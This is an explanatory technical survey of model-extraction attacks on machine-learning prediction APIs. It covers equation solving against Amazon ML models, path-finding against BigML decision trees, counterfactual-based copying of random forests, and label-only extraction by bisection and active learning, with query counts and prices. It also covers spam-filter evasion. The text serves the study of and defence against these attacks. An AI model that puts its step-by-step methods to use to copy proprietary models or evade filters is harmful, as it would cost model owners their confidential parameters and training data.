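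Widening the surrogate doesn't always eliminate bad local minima. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) proves that, for one kind of ReLU network with positive output weights, a bad local minimum can survive however many units the surrogate has. The construction splits one unit into several that point in the same direction, which doesn't help the optimiser escape. The proof doesn't show that training often ends in such a minimum. An attacker can also try again from a different random starting point using the same answers, which takes more computing time but no further queries.

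### The attack on Amazon

In the experiments above, the attacker supplies the feature vector directly. Amazon's service transformed the raw inputs first, so Tramèr and colleagues had to recover that transformation before they could write the equations.

They began with a handwritten-digit classifier with 64 numerical features and ten classes. They had switched off Amazon's quantile binning of numerical features, so the attack was the ordinary one for a softmax model. With 10 × 65 = 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost $0.07, they obtained a copy that agreed with the target on every tested input.

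With Amazon's default settings, the equations involve one unknown coefficient for every category and every bin. The attacker can see the categories in the input format, but the bin edges depend on the confidential training data. AWS's *Data Transformations Reference* states that an owner could request between 5 and 1,000 bins per numerical variable. The attack proceeded as follows:

1. Choose a numerical feature and hold the others fixed. Query both ends of its range, and keep halving any interval whose two ends give different outputs until it is no longer than 0.001. A change in output marks a bin edge.
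2. Repeat for every numerical feature. The attacker can now convert any raw input into the same list of indicators as Amazon.
3. Send partial queries that specify a single feature, each of which isolates one coefficient per class once the intercept is subtracted.
4. Solve for the coefficients, reusing the answers from the search for the bin edges.

If two neighbouring bins have the same coefficient, the search will miss the edge between them, but that edge has no effect on predictions. The search uses most of the attack's queries. Locating an edge to within 0.001 in a range of width 1 takes ten halvings, so finding the 49 edges of a feature with 50 bins could take about 490 queries.

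The results for all four Amazon models were:

| Model | Binning | Queries | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Off | 650 | 70 s | $0.07 |
| Circles | On | 278 | 28 s | $0.03 |
| Iris | On | 644 | 68 s | $0.07 |
| Adult (income) | On | 1,485 | 149 s | $0.15 |

Every copy matched its target on 100% of the tested inputs. Without binning, three queries would have been enough for Circles, a synthetic dataset with two features and two classes. The prices cover only prediction fees. AWS also charges for reserving capacity for as long as a model has a real-time endpoint, the address that receives such queries.

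Tramèr and colleagues attacked only their own models, using the service's normal interface and without trying to bypass its access controls. They notified the affected companies in February 2016. Amazon didn't let even owners download their models, so the attack still recovered parameters that the service withheld. But it didn't show whether Amazon would have noticed someone extracting another customer's model.

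The researchers call their method of checking guesses about undocumented details "extract-and-test". It doesn't necessarily need new queries for each guess, because the attacker can reuse the same answers. The researchers concluded that Amazon used softmax for multiclass models and BigML used one-vs-rest. AWS's *Learning Algorithm* confirms the use of softmax, which it calls multinomial logistic regression.

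### Other transformations and training settings

Some transformations need no separate attack. If a service subtracts a mean μ from a feature and divides by a standard deviation s, a weight w on the transformed feature is equivalent to a weight w/s on the raw one, with wμ/s subtracted from the intercept. The attacker can solve for these parameters directly, without learning μ or s. The same holds for any model whose first step is a weighted sum of its inputs, including the neural networks above.

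Text processing is harder to recover. Tramèr and colleagues did not test it, but they expected that an attacker could do it. AWS offered a transformation that creates a feature for each word and each pair of adjacent words. In a logistic regression, the score for "refund now" would then include coefficients for "refund", "now" and the pair. An attacker could query each word alone, then subtract both words' effects from the score for the full text to find the pair's coefficient. They would have to do this for every word and pair that affects the model, without knowing in advance which ones do.

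Equations can also reveal how the owner trained the model. Many training algorithms choose parameters w to minimise L(w) + λR(w), where L measures the error on the training data, R penalises large weights and the hyperparameter λ sets the strength of the penalty. If L and R are smooth, the slope of the whole expression is zero at the minimum:

∇L(w) + λ∇R(w) = 0.

Once the attacker knows w, λ is the only unknown, and there is one equation for each parameter. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) credits this idea to *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018), which reports recovering hyperparameters accurately, including from Amazon Machine Learning. Since L depends on the training data, these equations are most useful to someone who already has the data, such as a customer who uploaded it and wants to know how the service chose λ.

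### Models that contain their training data

In kernel logistic regression, some of the unknowns are themselves training records. The model replaces the weighted sum for class i with

Σᵣ αᵢ,ᵣ K(x, xᵣ) + βᵢ.

The representers xᵣ are records from the training set. The kernel K measures how similar the input is to each one, and the weights αᵢ,ᵣ determine how much that similarity counts towards class i. An attacker who solves for all the parameters therefore solves for the representers too.

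Tramèr and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, each with 64 pixels. Their first target had 20 representers and 1,490 unknowns in total. They started from random images and fitted 50,000 equations, assuming that the attacker knew the number of representers. Some of the recovered images clearly resembled individual training digits. An attacker who overestimated the number of representers could still find a solution, because the extra ones can have weights of zero.

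They also tried a guess that was far too low, with the attacker looking for only ten representers when the second target used all 1,257 training images. The ten recovered images seemed to resemble the average digit of each class instead of any one person's handwriting. The evidence in both tests is a few pictures, with no measurement of how much private information they reveal. None of the machine-learning services offered kernel logistic regression at the time, so the leak was a risk for custom models, not for customers of those services.

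### Reconstructing faces from a copied model

Extraction can expose training data even when the model contains no training records. Fredrikson and colleagues trained a softmax model to recognise 40 people from images of 92 by 112 pixels, then reconstructed their faces using model inversion, which searches for the image that gives the highest probability for a chosen person. Without access to the model's parameters, reconstructing each face took about 20,600 queries, or roughly 800,000 for all 40 people.

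Tramèr and colleagues copied the model first and then ran the inversion on the copy. The model has 412,160 unknown weights, and they report solving a system of 41,216 equations, which has many solutions. The one they found gave probabilities that differed from the target's by about 0.001, and the faces reconstructed from the copy looked the same as those from the original.

These figures are inconsistent. The paper also gives 41,216 as the number of queries, and each query returns 40 probabilities, so the queries would supply about 1.6 million equations, four times the number of unknowns. If 41,216 is instead the number of equations, about 1,030 queries would have supplied them. The paper's claim that extraction reduced the number of queries by a factor of 20 and its estimate that sending them would take under an hour are both based on 41,216 queries. It is therefore uncertain whether the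 attack succeeded with fewer equations than unknowns.

By the paper's figures, the saving in time was smaller than the saving in queries. Solving the system took 10 hours, compared with an estimated 16 hours to reconstruct all 40 faces by querying the original. For a single face, extraction would have been much slower than querying the original, which took 24 minutes.

### Where equation solving fails

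To write down the equations, the attacker must know what kind of model produced the answers. An attacker who doesn't know could in principle fit a neural network instead, since one with a large enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on the 530-parameter softmax model, using a surrogate with 1,000 hidden units and 111,005 parameters. After 5,300 queries, ten times as many as the softmax copy had needed, the surrogate agreed with the target on 99.5% of labels. Its probabilities differed from the target's by about 0.01, compared with less than 10⁻⁷ for the softmax copy.

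An attacker has less work to do if they identify the model class first, by extract-and-test or from the pattern of answers. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) showed that a sequence of queries can reveal a neural network's architecture and how its owner trained it. An attacker who knows the architecture knows which equations to write, but still has to solve them.

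For deep networks, the main obstacle is solving the equations. The introduction to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* lists deep neural networks among the models extracted, but the networks in its equation-solving experiments had one hidden layer of 20 units. If five queries per parameter were still enough for a network with a million parameters, extraction would take five million queries, or $500 at Amazon's 2016 price. An attacker might pay that, but the experiments give no evidence that the optimiser would find a good solution at that size. Later attacks on deep ReLU networks avoid this search by locating the inputs at which individual units switch on and off.

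The method fails on decision trees for a different reason. Further queries to the same leaf yield no new equations, so the attacker has to search for the thresholds between leaves, much as Tramèr and colleagues searched for Amazon's bin edges. A tree is harder to search because the relevant threshold for one feature can depend on the values of the others.

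## Recovering a decision tree path by path

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes, one per leaf. Its output is constant inside each box and jumps at the edges, so further queries to the same leaf give an attacker no new equations, and an optimiser has no gradient to follow.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore replaced equation solving with a search they call path-finding. The attacker only needs to tell whether two inputs reached the same leaf, and the label and confidence together are usually enough to identify the leaf. In a regression tree, which predicts a number, the prediction alone is often enough. If the service accepts partial queries, a query can stop at an internal node, so internal nodes have identifiers too.

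### Searching from leaf to leaf

The basic algorithm uses only complete inputs:

1. Send a random input and note the identifier of the leaf it reaches.
2. Take each continuous feature in turn, holding the others fixed. Query both ends of its range and, if the identifiers differ, keep halving the interval until every change is located to within a chosen step ε.
3. Take each categorical feature in turn and try all its categories.
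4. Record which intervals and categories lead to the current leaf. These are the leaf's conditions.
5. For each other leaf that turned up, add an input that reaches it to a queue.
6. Take the next input from the queue, skip it if the attack has already explored its leaf, and otherwise repeat from step 2. Stop when the queue is empty.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a small tree that has two features, Size (from 0 to 100) and Color. The tree first tests Color and sends yellow and orange inputs straight to leaf 6. It sends the rest to leaf 1 if Size is at most 40 and to leaf 5 if Size is over 60. For sizes in between, it tests Color again and has a separate leaf for each remaining colour:

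| Leaf | Color | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red, blue or green | Up to 40 |
| 2 | Red | Over 40, up to 60 |
| 3 | Blue | Over 40, up to 60 |
| 4 | Green | Over 40, up to 60 |
| 5 | Red, blue or green | Over 60 |
| 6 | Yellow or orange | Any |

Suppose the attack starts with a red input of size 50, which reaches leaf 2. Changing the size to 0 leads to leaf 1, and changing it to 100 leads to leaf 5, so the tree must test Size. Bisection finds the thresholds at 40 and 60. Returning to size 50 and changing the colour leads to leaf 3 for blue, leaf 4 for green, and leaf 6 for yellow and orange. The attacker now knows that leaf 2 requires a red input with a size above 40 and at most 60.

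With ε = 1, this takes 19 queries: one for the starting input, two for the ends of the range, twelve for the thresholds and four for the other colours. The queue then contains one input for each of the other five leaves. Exploring these inputs the same way fills in the rest of the table.

The algorithm finds every leaf if all the identifiers are unique and no interval between thresholds is narrower than ε. Suppose it stops without reaching some leaf L. Among the leaves it did reach, take the one whose path follows L's path furthest. The two paths split at a node that tests some feature. When the algorithm explored the reached leaf, it varied that feature over its whole range, so it must have found an input that takes L's branch at that node. It would have queued that input and reached a leaf whose path follows L's further, which contradicts the choice of leaf.

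For a tree with m leaves, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to

m × (d_cat × k + d_cont × m × log₂(b/ε)),

where d_cat is the number of categorical features, each with k categories, and d_cont is the number of continuous features, each with a range of width b. The second m allows for the worst case, in which every test in the tree uses the same feature. If all features are binary, the bound falls to m × d, where d is the number of features. The best method that Tramèr and colleagues knew of for extracting binary trees from labels alone has a cost that depends on 2 to the power of the tree's depth. For a very lopsided tree, that number can be exponential in m.

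The algorithm returns a list of leaves and their conditions, which is enough to reproduce every prediction. It doesn't recover the order of the tests or show when a path tests the same feature twice. *TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated tests indicate how important a feature is and can reveal something about the training data.

### Starting with an empty query

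The complete-input algorithm does a lot of redundant work. It tests every feature at every leaf, and it may locate the same threshold near the root repeatedly from the leaves below. Tramèr and colleagues' top-down variant avoids much of this by using partial queries to recover the tree one layer at a time.

In the example, a query with no features returns the identifier of the root. Adding only a size changes nothing, because the root doesn't test Size. Adding only a colour returns a different identifier, so the root must test Color. Red, blue and green all lead to the same internal node, while yellow and orange lead to leaf 6. The attacker then keeps the colour red and adds a size, which reveals the thresholds at 40 and 60. A red input between those thresholds continues to leaf 2 without stopping at the second Color test, because it already specifies a colour. The attacker has to try blue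 and green there to discover that test.

### Eight trees from BigML

Tramèr and colleagues tested both algorithms on eight trees that BigML's users had made public. They downloaded the trees and queried them locally, using only the information that the online service included in its responses. The IRS tree predicts a US state from tax records, the GSS tree predicts how happy a survey respondent is, and the Email Importance tree predicts whether Gmail marks a message as important. Medical Cover and Bitcoin Price are regression trees. The step ε was 0.001, and fidelity here is agreement on test cases:

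| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Fidelity, complete queries | Number of queries | Fidelity, partial queries | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 100.00% | 101,057 | 100.00% | 29,609 |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 92.45% | 3,652 | 100.00% | 4,013 |
| GSS Survey | 159 | 113 | 99.98% | 7,434 | 100.00% | 2,752 |
| Email Importance | 109 | 55 | 99.13% | 12,888 | 99.81% | 4,081 |
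| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 87.20% | 42,324 | 99.70% | 21,808 |
| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 100.00% | 1,722 | 100.00% | 1,150 |
| Medical Cover | 49 | 49 | 100.00% | 5,966 | 100.00% | 1,788 |
| Bitcoin Price | 155 | 155 | 100.00% | 31,956 | 100.00% | 7,390 |

Both algorithms perfectly copied every tree with unique identifiers. Partial queries reduced the number of queries by 33% to 77% on seven of the trees. The Steak Survey tree took slightly more queries with partial inputs, but only because the complete-input algorithm had missed most of the leaves and stopped early. Partial queries raised the copy's fidelity on uniformly random inputs from 86.40% to 100% for that tree.

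Extracting a decision tree takes many more queries than extracting a logistic regression. The German Credit tree has 11 features and took 1,150 queries even with partial inputs, whereas a binary logistic regression with 11 features takes 12. The attacker also has to wait for answers before choosing the next queries. At BigML's 500 milliseconds per reply, sending the IRS tree's queries one at a time would have taken about 4 hours with partial inputs and 14 hours without. The attacker's own computation took under 10 seconds per tree for the top-down variant and under 6 minutes for the other algorithm.

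The researchers also ran the attack online. They trained the German Credit tree, which predicts loan risk, in one BigML account and set it up as a black box that could charge for predictions. From another account, they looked up the number, types and ranges of its features in BigML's public gallery, then extracted the tree. The complete-input algorithm took 1,722 queries and about 17 minutes, and the top-down variant took 1,150 queries and between 10 and 11 minutes. Both recovered the conditions of all 26 leaves exactly, even though two leaves had the same label and confidence.

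### When the search misses leaves

Classification trees often have several leaves with the same identifier. BigML calculated a leaf's confidence from the training records that reached it, so leaves with the same label and similar records could have equal confidences. This probably explains the many duplicates in the Steak Survey tree, which had 193 leaves but only 430 training records. With just over two records per leaf on average, few confidence values were possible. Rounding the confidence values creates more duplicates, so it can be used as a defence.

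A duplicate can make the attacker mistake a new leaf for one already explored. Tramèr and colleagues largely avoid this by checking whether the input meets the explored leaf's conditions. If it doesn't, it must have reached a different leaf.

Duplicate identifiers cause more harm during bisection. Suppose that leaves 1 and 5 of the example tree share an identifier and the attack starts with a red input of size 20. Sizes 0 and 100 return the same identifier, so the attack treats Size as irrelevant. It then finds leaf 6 by changing the colour, but it never tries a size between 40 and 60, so it misses leaves 2, 3 and 4. Unique identifiers prevent this error because each leaf is a box: if both ends of an interval reach the same leaf, every point between them does too.

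Partial queries help because they reveal internal nodes. In the same example, a query specifying only the colour red stops at the first Size test. BigML's list of fields would show that this node tests Size, so the attacker would know to keep looking for a threshold. Such information may explain how the top-down variant copied the Steak Survey tree perfectly despite its many duplicates.

The search can also miss a leaf between two thresholds that are less than ε apart. With ε = 1 and thresholds at 40.2 and 40.7, for example, the attacker would probably see a single change and never find the leaf between them. Missing this leaf has no effect if real sizes are always whole numbers, but it matters if many real inputs have sizes between 40.2 and 40.7. Making ε ten times smaller reduces the risk and adds only three or four queries per threshold.

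A more serious limitation is that path-finding depends on detailed API responses. *BarkBeetle* (2025), which describes an attack that steals trees by injecting faults into their computation, argues that earlier attacks rely on some of the information an attacker wants to extract. For example, BigML's list of fields names the features that the tree tests. When Sander and colleagues evaluated earlier attacks without such detailed responses, the extracted trees often performed poorly, and some attacks didn't work at all.

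Sander and colleagues assume that the API returns only predictions and rejects partial queries, but that the attacker controls the operating system or hypervisor of the computer running the tree. The tree runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that should keep it secret even from that attacker. By monitoring the processor's activity, which an ordinary API customer can't do, they could see whether each test sent the input left or right. The sequence of turns identifies a leaf uniquely even if its label and confidence don't. They also used it to recover the order of the tests and any repeated features.

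### Random forests and boosted trees

Many services combine the predictions of a large number of trees. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the data and averages their predictions or takes a vote. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) writes the score of a boosted model with M trees as

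f(x) = v₁(ℓ₁(x)) + … + v_M(ℓ_M(x)),

where ℓₘ(x) is the leaf that x reaches in tree m and vₘ is the value of that leaf.

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues suspected that such ensembles would resist extraction better than single trees, and that attackers would get only coarse approximations. They didn't test this. One reason to expect it is that an ensemble's output no longer identifies a leaf. For example, one tree might add −0.2 for low incomes and 0.3 for high ones, while another adds −0.1 for younger applicants and 0.4 for older ones. A score of 0.2 could then come from an older applicant with a low income or a younger one with a high income.

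The number of combinations also grows quickly. Twenty trees that each make one test on a different yes-or-no feature have 40 leaves in total but divide the input space into more than a million boxes.

An attacker can copy the behaviour of an ensemble without recovering its trees, however, because a single decision tree can represent the same function. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, used this fact to copy random forests exactly. Their attack needs a service that accepts an input and a region, and returns the nearest point in that region with a different label. It works as follows:

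1. Start with the whole input space as the region and query its centre.
2. If the service returns a point with a different label, split the region at the value of each feature that changed. Add the resulting regions to a queue.
3. If no such point exists, the whole region has one label, so make it a leaf of the copy.
4. Repeat with the next region until the queue is empty.

For example, let both features range from 0 to 1. The attacker queries (0.5, 0.5), and the service returns (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature differs, so the attacker splits the space at 0.4 on that feature and continues with each part. Because the service confirms that every final region has a single label, the copy is functionally equivalent to the target. The attack works the same way whether the target contains one tree or hundreds.

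On single trees, the attack by Khouna and colleagues needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding, which they ran with ε = 0.00001. The comparison favours their attack because each of its queries makes the service search a whole region for the nearest point where the label changes. They ran that search with an optimisation program that had access to the target model.

The researchers tested random forests only on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. The attack reached 100% fidelity with fewer queries than two earlier attacks that trained surrogate models on counterfactuals. The number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes in the forest, which they attribute to redundancy between the trees. The dataset may also have kept this growth slow. It has only five features, three binary and two with ordered, discrete values, so additional trees soon run out of new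 places to split.

Forests with more features could be much harder to copy. Five features with ten thresholds each can produce 11⁵ = 161,051 boxes. If neighbouring boxes have different labels, like the squares of a chessboard, the attacker needs at least one query per box. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other attack that repeatedly divides the space in this way has a better worst-case guarantee.

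These results show that a forest's size alone doesn't protect it. But they don't settle the 2016 conjecture for ordinary prediction APIs because, as Magara and colleagues observed, deployed services rarely offer this kind of counterfactual. Khouna and colleagues have since reported that the attack also works when the counterfactuals aren't the nearest ones. Proving that the copy is exact still requires the service to indicate reliably when a region contains no counterfactual.

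The evidence for boosted trees is weaker. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* covers them in its theory but not in its experiments. Oksuz and colleagues list one study, by Kuppa and Le-Khac, that attacked boosted trees by training surrogates on counterfactuals. These surrogates were more accurate than those trained on predictions alone, which is a much weaker result than exact extraction.

Boosted models would be easier to extract if a service disclosed how much each tree contributed to the score. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* proposes using those contributions to explain individual predictions. An attacker could then use each contribution to identify the leaf reached in that tree, and run path-finding on every tree separately while reusing the same query responses.

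## Extraction when only class labels are returned

Equation solving needs confidence values, and path-finding uses them to tell leaves apart. If a service returns only the predicted class, an attacker can still search for the inputs at which the class changes. This takes more queries but is often enough to copy the model's decisions.

### Learning from yes-or-no answers

Learning theorists studied this problem long before companies sold predictions. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) considered a learner who tries to identify an unknown set by asking whether particular items belong to it. She called each such question a membership query, and each answer provides one bit. Asking a two-class model for a label is a membership query for the set of inputs that the model labels positive.

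Membership queries are almost useless if the set of positive inputs has no structure the learner can use. Suppose a model labels exactly one of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits as positive. Each negative answer rules out only one string, so the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries, or 1,048,575 for strings of 20 bits. Linear classifiers are much easier to extract. Their decision boundary is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more, so a few points on the boundary determine the label of every input.

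### Bisection to a linear boundary

If two inputs have different labels, a linear boundary crosses the segment between them exactly once. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries shrink the segment to 1/1,024 of its original length.

If the API for the model in the equation-solving example, with w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5, returns only the sign of 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, an attacker can still locate the decision boundary by bisection. The input (0, 0) is positive and (−1, 0) is negative, and bisection between them converges on (−0.25, 0). Bisection between (0, 0) and (0, 1), which is negative, converges on (0, 0.5). Only one line passes through both boundary points, and the label at (0, 0) shows which side of it is positive.

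Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, extended this idea to any number of continuous features. Their attack starts with one input from each class:

1. Change the features of the positive input to the values of the negative one, one at a time, until the label flips. The feature that changed last must have a non-zero weight.
2. Bisect on that feature to find an input very close to the boundary.
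3. Set the feature's weight to 1 or −1, depending on which direction makes the label positive, and move the input one unit away from the boundary along that feature.
4. From there, change each other feature separately until the label flips, and locate the change by bisection. If the label flips after a change of t, the feature's weight has magnitude 1/|t|. If it doesn't flip within a preset distance in either direction, treat the weight as zero.

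In the example, the attacker might set the first weight to 1 and move from (−0.25, 0) to (−1.25, 0). The label then flips when the second feature reaches −2, so that feature's weight is −0.5. The attack recovers w = (1, −0.5) and β = 0.25, half the true values.

### What labels leave undetermined

Label queries cannot reveal the missing factor of two, because multiplying all the parameters by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged. The scaling does change the confidences. The true model gives (1, 0) a probability of 0.924, while a copy with doubled parameters gives it 0.993.

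The attacker can't separate the intercept from the service's cut-off using labels alone either. If the service requires a probability of at least 0.7 for a positive label, the boundary lies where the logit is 0.847, and the attacker recovers an intercept of −0.347 instead of the true 0.5 (again up to a positive factor).

This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the decisions. But a bank that also needs confidence values would have to estimate the scale another way, for example from past loans with known outcomes. The resulting probabilities could be sensible, but they wouldn't necessarily match the target model's.

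### Features that are either present or absent

Bisection requires features that the attacker can change gradually, but a spam filter may record only whether each word is present. Lowd and Meek proved that for linear classifiers with such features, even deciding whether a given feature can affect the label is NP-complete. A feature with a tiny weight affects the label only if some combination of the other features brings the score almost exactly to the threshold, and finding that combination can be as hard as finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

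A spammer can get past a filter without learning all its weights, however. Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and looked for the smallest set of word changes that would get a spam message through. Their algorithm started from a legitimate message and repeatedly removed differences between it and the spam message, or replaced two differences with one, as long as the filter still accepted the result. The algorithm guarantees at most twice the minimum number of changes, and in more than half of the successful runs it was within 17% of the minimum.

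With 1,000 common words to choose from, the median run took about 25,000 queries against one filter and 10,000 against the other. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the medians were 261,000 and 119,000. These figures exclude the 16.3% and 27.6% of runs, respectively, in which the search could not start because swapping words in the message body revealed no relevant features.

In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the work on evasion to some curved boundaries. Their algorithms apply when either the accepted or the rejected inputs form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The algorithms find near-optimal ways to evade the classifier without recovering its boundary.

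### Retraining a surrogate

Instead of calculating weights from boundary points, an attacker can treat the target's labels as correct answers and train a surrogate on them. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* compares three ways of choosing the queries:

- Uniform retraining draws all the inputs at random from the feature space.
- Line-search retraining uses bisection to find inputs close to the target's decision boundary.
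- Adaptive retraining works in rounds. With 1,000 queries and ten rounds, for example, the attacker trains a first surrogate on 100 random inputs, then queries 100 inputs along the surrogate's own boundary, where it is least certain. After retraining on all the answers, the attacker repeats the process.

In adaptive retraining, the attacker can choose the next inputs without querying the target, because the surrogate runs on the attacker's computer. Line searches find the boundary by querying the target, and many of those queries are close together.

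Tramèr and colleagues first tested the strategies on binary logistic regressions. Adaptive retraining did best of the three, and when few queries were allowed it also beat the Lowd–Meek attack, which runs a separate line search for every feature. Lowd–Meek was the most efficient once there were enough queries for all those searches. It took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, roughly 50 times as many as equation solving. At Amazon's 2016 price, 2,050 queries would have cost about 21 cents, so withholding confidence values gave these models little protection.

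The table shows how many queries retraining took on average, compared with equation solving:

| Target | Queries, labels only | Agreement | Queries, with confidences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary logistic regression | 827 | Over 99% | 41 | 100% |
| Softmax regression | 26,000 | Over 99.9% | 260 | 100% |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 108,200 | 99.16% | 5,410 | Over 99.9% |
| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | 2,050 | Over 99% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

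For softmax models, adaptive retraining was clearly the best strategy, while line searches did no better than random queries. The hundredfold increase in queries understates the value of exact confidences. Copying the handwritten-digit classifier, which has 64 features and ten classes, took 65,000 queries with labels alone. With exact confidences, an attacker could in principle copy it with only 65 queries by taking logarithms of probability ratios.

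For the neural networks, neither adaptive retraining nor line searches helped much. Agreement was 99.16% on test cases, as shown in the table, and 98.24% on uniformly random inputs. The paper prints both figures as error rates, but they must be agreement rates, since a copy that disagreed with its target on 99% of inputs would be a failure. At Amazon's price, 108,200 queries would have cost about $11. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that such an attack would save money compared with paying for predictions.

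A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. The SVMs in the table use a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which allows the boundary to curve. SVMs don't produce probabilities, so equation solving could not be used to extract them.

Retraining also works when the service itself converts categorical inputs into 0/1 indicators. The Lowd–Meek attack fails in that case because the attacker can't vary an indicator continuously. Tramèr and colleagues found that adaptive retraining copied linear models about as well with this restriction as without it.

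### Extraction as active learning

Adaptive retraining comes from active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. Active learning was originally meant to reduce human labelling. Suppose a one-dimensional classifier switches from negative to positive somewhere between 0 and 1. Locating the switch to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 randomly chosen labelled points, but only ten if the learner can choose each point to halve the remaining interval.

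*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) made the connection precise. In one form of active learning, the learner selects from a supply of real examples, while in another, called query synthesis, it can invent any input. A human annotator may struggle to label an invented image that looks like static, but a prediction API will normally label it. An attacker can therefore use any query-synthesis algorithm for extraction by sending its queries to the target, with the same number of queries and the same guarantee.

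The researchers tested this on linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, using an existing algorithm that tracks which weight vectors are still consistent with the answers. It chooses each query to rule out as many of the remaining vectors as possible. On the digits data, with 64 features, 900 queries brought the copy's weight vector to within 0.0001 of the target's, with both scaled to length 1. On breast cancer data, the same precision took 400 queries. The Lowd–Meek attack took more than twice as many and ended with an error of 0.162, although it wasn't designed to minimise this measure.

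The experiments stopped once the copy's weights were close enough to the true ones, which a real attacker can't check. Stopping when the copy no longer changed gave similar results. A small error in the weights doesn't guarantee high fidelity, because many real cases may lie close to the decision boundary.

For SVMs with RBF kernels, Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated random inputs, scored them with the current surrogate, and queried only the one nearest its decision boundary before retraining. This took 5 to more than 200 times fewer queries than the 2016 version of adaptive retraining. But on three of the four datasets, the copy's test accuracy was about 3 to 4 percentage points lower, so part of the reduction in queries came from accepting a less accurate copy.

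They also copied decision trees from labels alone, which Tramèr and colleagues had not tried. Their method is more likely to query an input if two trees that fit the earlier answers about equally well classify it differently. Copying a tree trained on census data took 244,188 queries, compared with 18,323 for path-finding. The copy was 80.2% accurate and the target 81.2%. The result for the Steak Survey tree is harder to interpret because the copy was 73.1% accurate and the target only 52.1%. If both figures refer to the true answers, the two trees must have disagreed on at least 21% of cases, so the copy was not faithful.

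*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) questions whether extraction can take so few queries when active learning on comparable problems gives less impressive results. It attributes much of the reported success to data that attackers already had. One of its examples is the neural network that Tramèr and colleagues copied with about a thousand queries. Data access doesn't explain that case well, because the attacker had no real records but did receive confidence values, which an ordinary active learner doesn't get. The criticism applies better to attacks that query a target with real text or photographs, as many attacks on large image models do.

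### Several boundaries and curved boundaries

With ten classes, 45 pairs of classes could share a boundary. A bisection that starts between a "3" and an "8" may find a "5" at the midpoint and end up on the boundary between "3" and "5". Some pairs may not share a boundary. The attacker has to divide the query budget among these boundaries, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest this is why line searches didn't help with softmax models.

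An attacker who finds a point on one part of a curved boundary learns little about the rest. In a network with ReLU units, the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at angles, and an attacker who has located one piece precisely may know nothing about another. Adaptive retraining has a related weakness. If the surrogate misses a small region of positive inputs entirely, it has no boundary in that region, so the attacker has no reason to query there.

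Some curved boundaries become flat after a suitable transformation. An SVM with a quadratic kernel is linear in the original features, their squares and their products, so the Lowd–Meek attack can work on those quantities instead. However, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that the attacker can only use points that correspond to real inputs. For example, no input has x₁ = 2 and x₁² = 9. This approach can't be used with an RBF kernel, which corresponds to infinitely many transformed features.

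### Lower bounds

Since a two-class label carries at most one bit, the precision an attacker wants sets a minimum number of queries. On the digits data, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' attack used 900 labels to recover 64 weights with an error of 0.0001. Guaranteeing that precision requires at least about 840 labels, so their attack was close to the minimum.

In general, this minimum grows as d log(1/ε) for d features and an error of ε. *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (Kelner, 2020) gives an algorithm that uses a nearly optimal number of labels for uniformly distributed inputs, again assuming that the boundary passes through the origin. This assumption makes the attacker's task easier because any input x that is not on the boundary has the opposite label to its mirror image −x, so the attacker can start bisecting immediately.

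Without that assumption, the attacker may first have to search for an input from the rarer class. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) gives a lower bound that grows as

min(1/p, 1/ε) + d log(1/ε),

where p is the share of inputs with the rarer label and ε is now the share of inputs that the copy gets wrong. If a fraud detector flags one random input in 10,000, finding the first flagged input takes about 10,000 random queries. An attacker who can tolerate an error larger than p can skip the search and always predict the common label. Lowd and Meek avoid this cost by assuming that the attacker already has an example of each class, which is realistic for a spammer.

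The paper also proves that, for these classifiers, choosing which examples to label from a given supply is not substantially better than labelling randomly chosen ones, unless the supply is exponentially large. The large savings from bisection therefore depend on the attacker being able to create new inputs.

For more complex models, the obstacle may be computing time. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* considers classes of functions that include constant-depth threshold circuits, which resemble neural networks with a fixed number of layers whose units output only 0 or 1. It shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to predict every function in these classes from membership queries if certain cryptographic problems, such as breaking RSA encryption, are as hard as experts believe. The proof relies on functions with encryption built into them, so it doesn't show that networks trained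 on ordinary data are hard to copy. Later attacks have recovered some deep ReLU networks from labels alone.

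## Training a surrogate for a deep network

A deep network can have millions of parameters, and its decision boundary is usually too irregular to trace by bisection. Most attackers therefore don't try to recover the parameters. They train a new network to give the same answers, usually in a loop:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Send them to the target and record its answers.
3. Train the surrogate to reproduce those answers.
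4. Use the surrogate to choose more inputs, and repeat until the query budget runs out.

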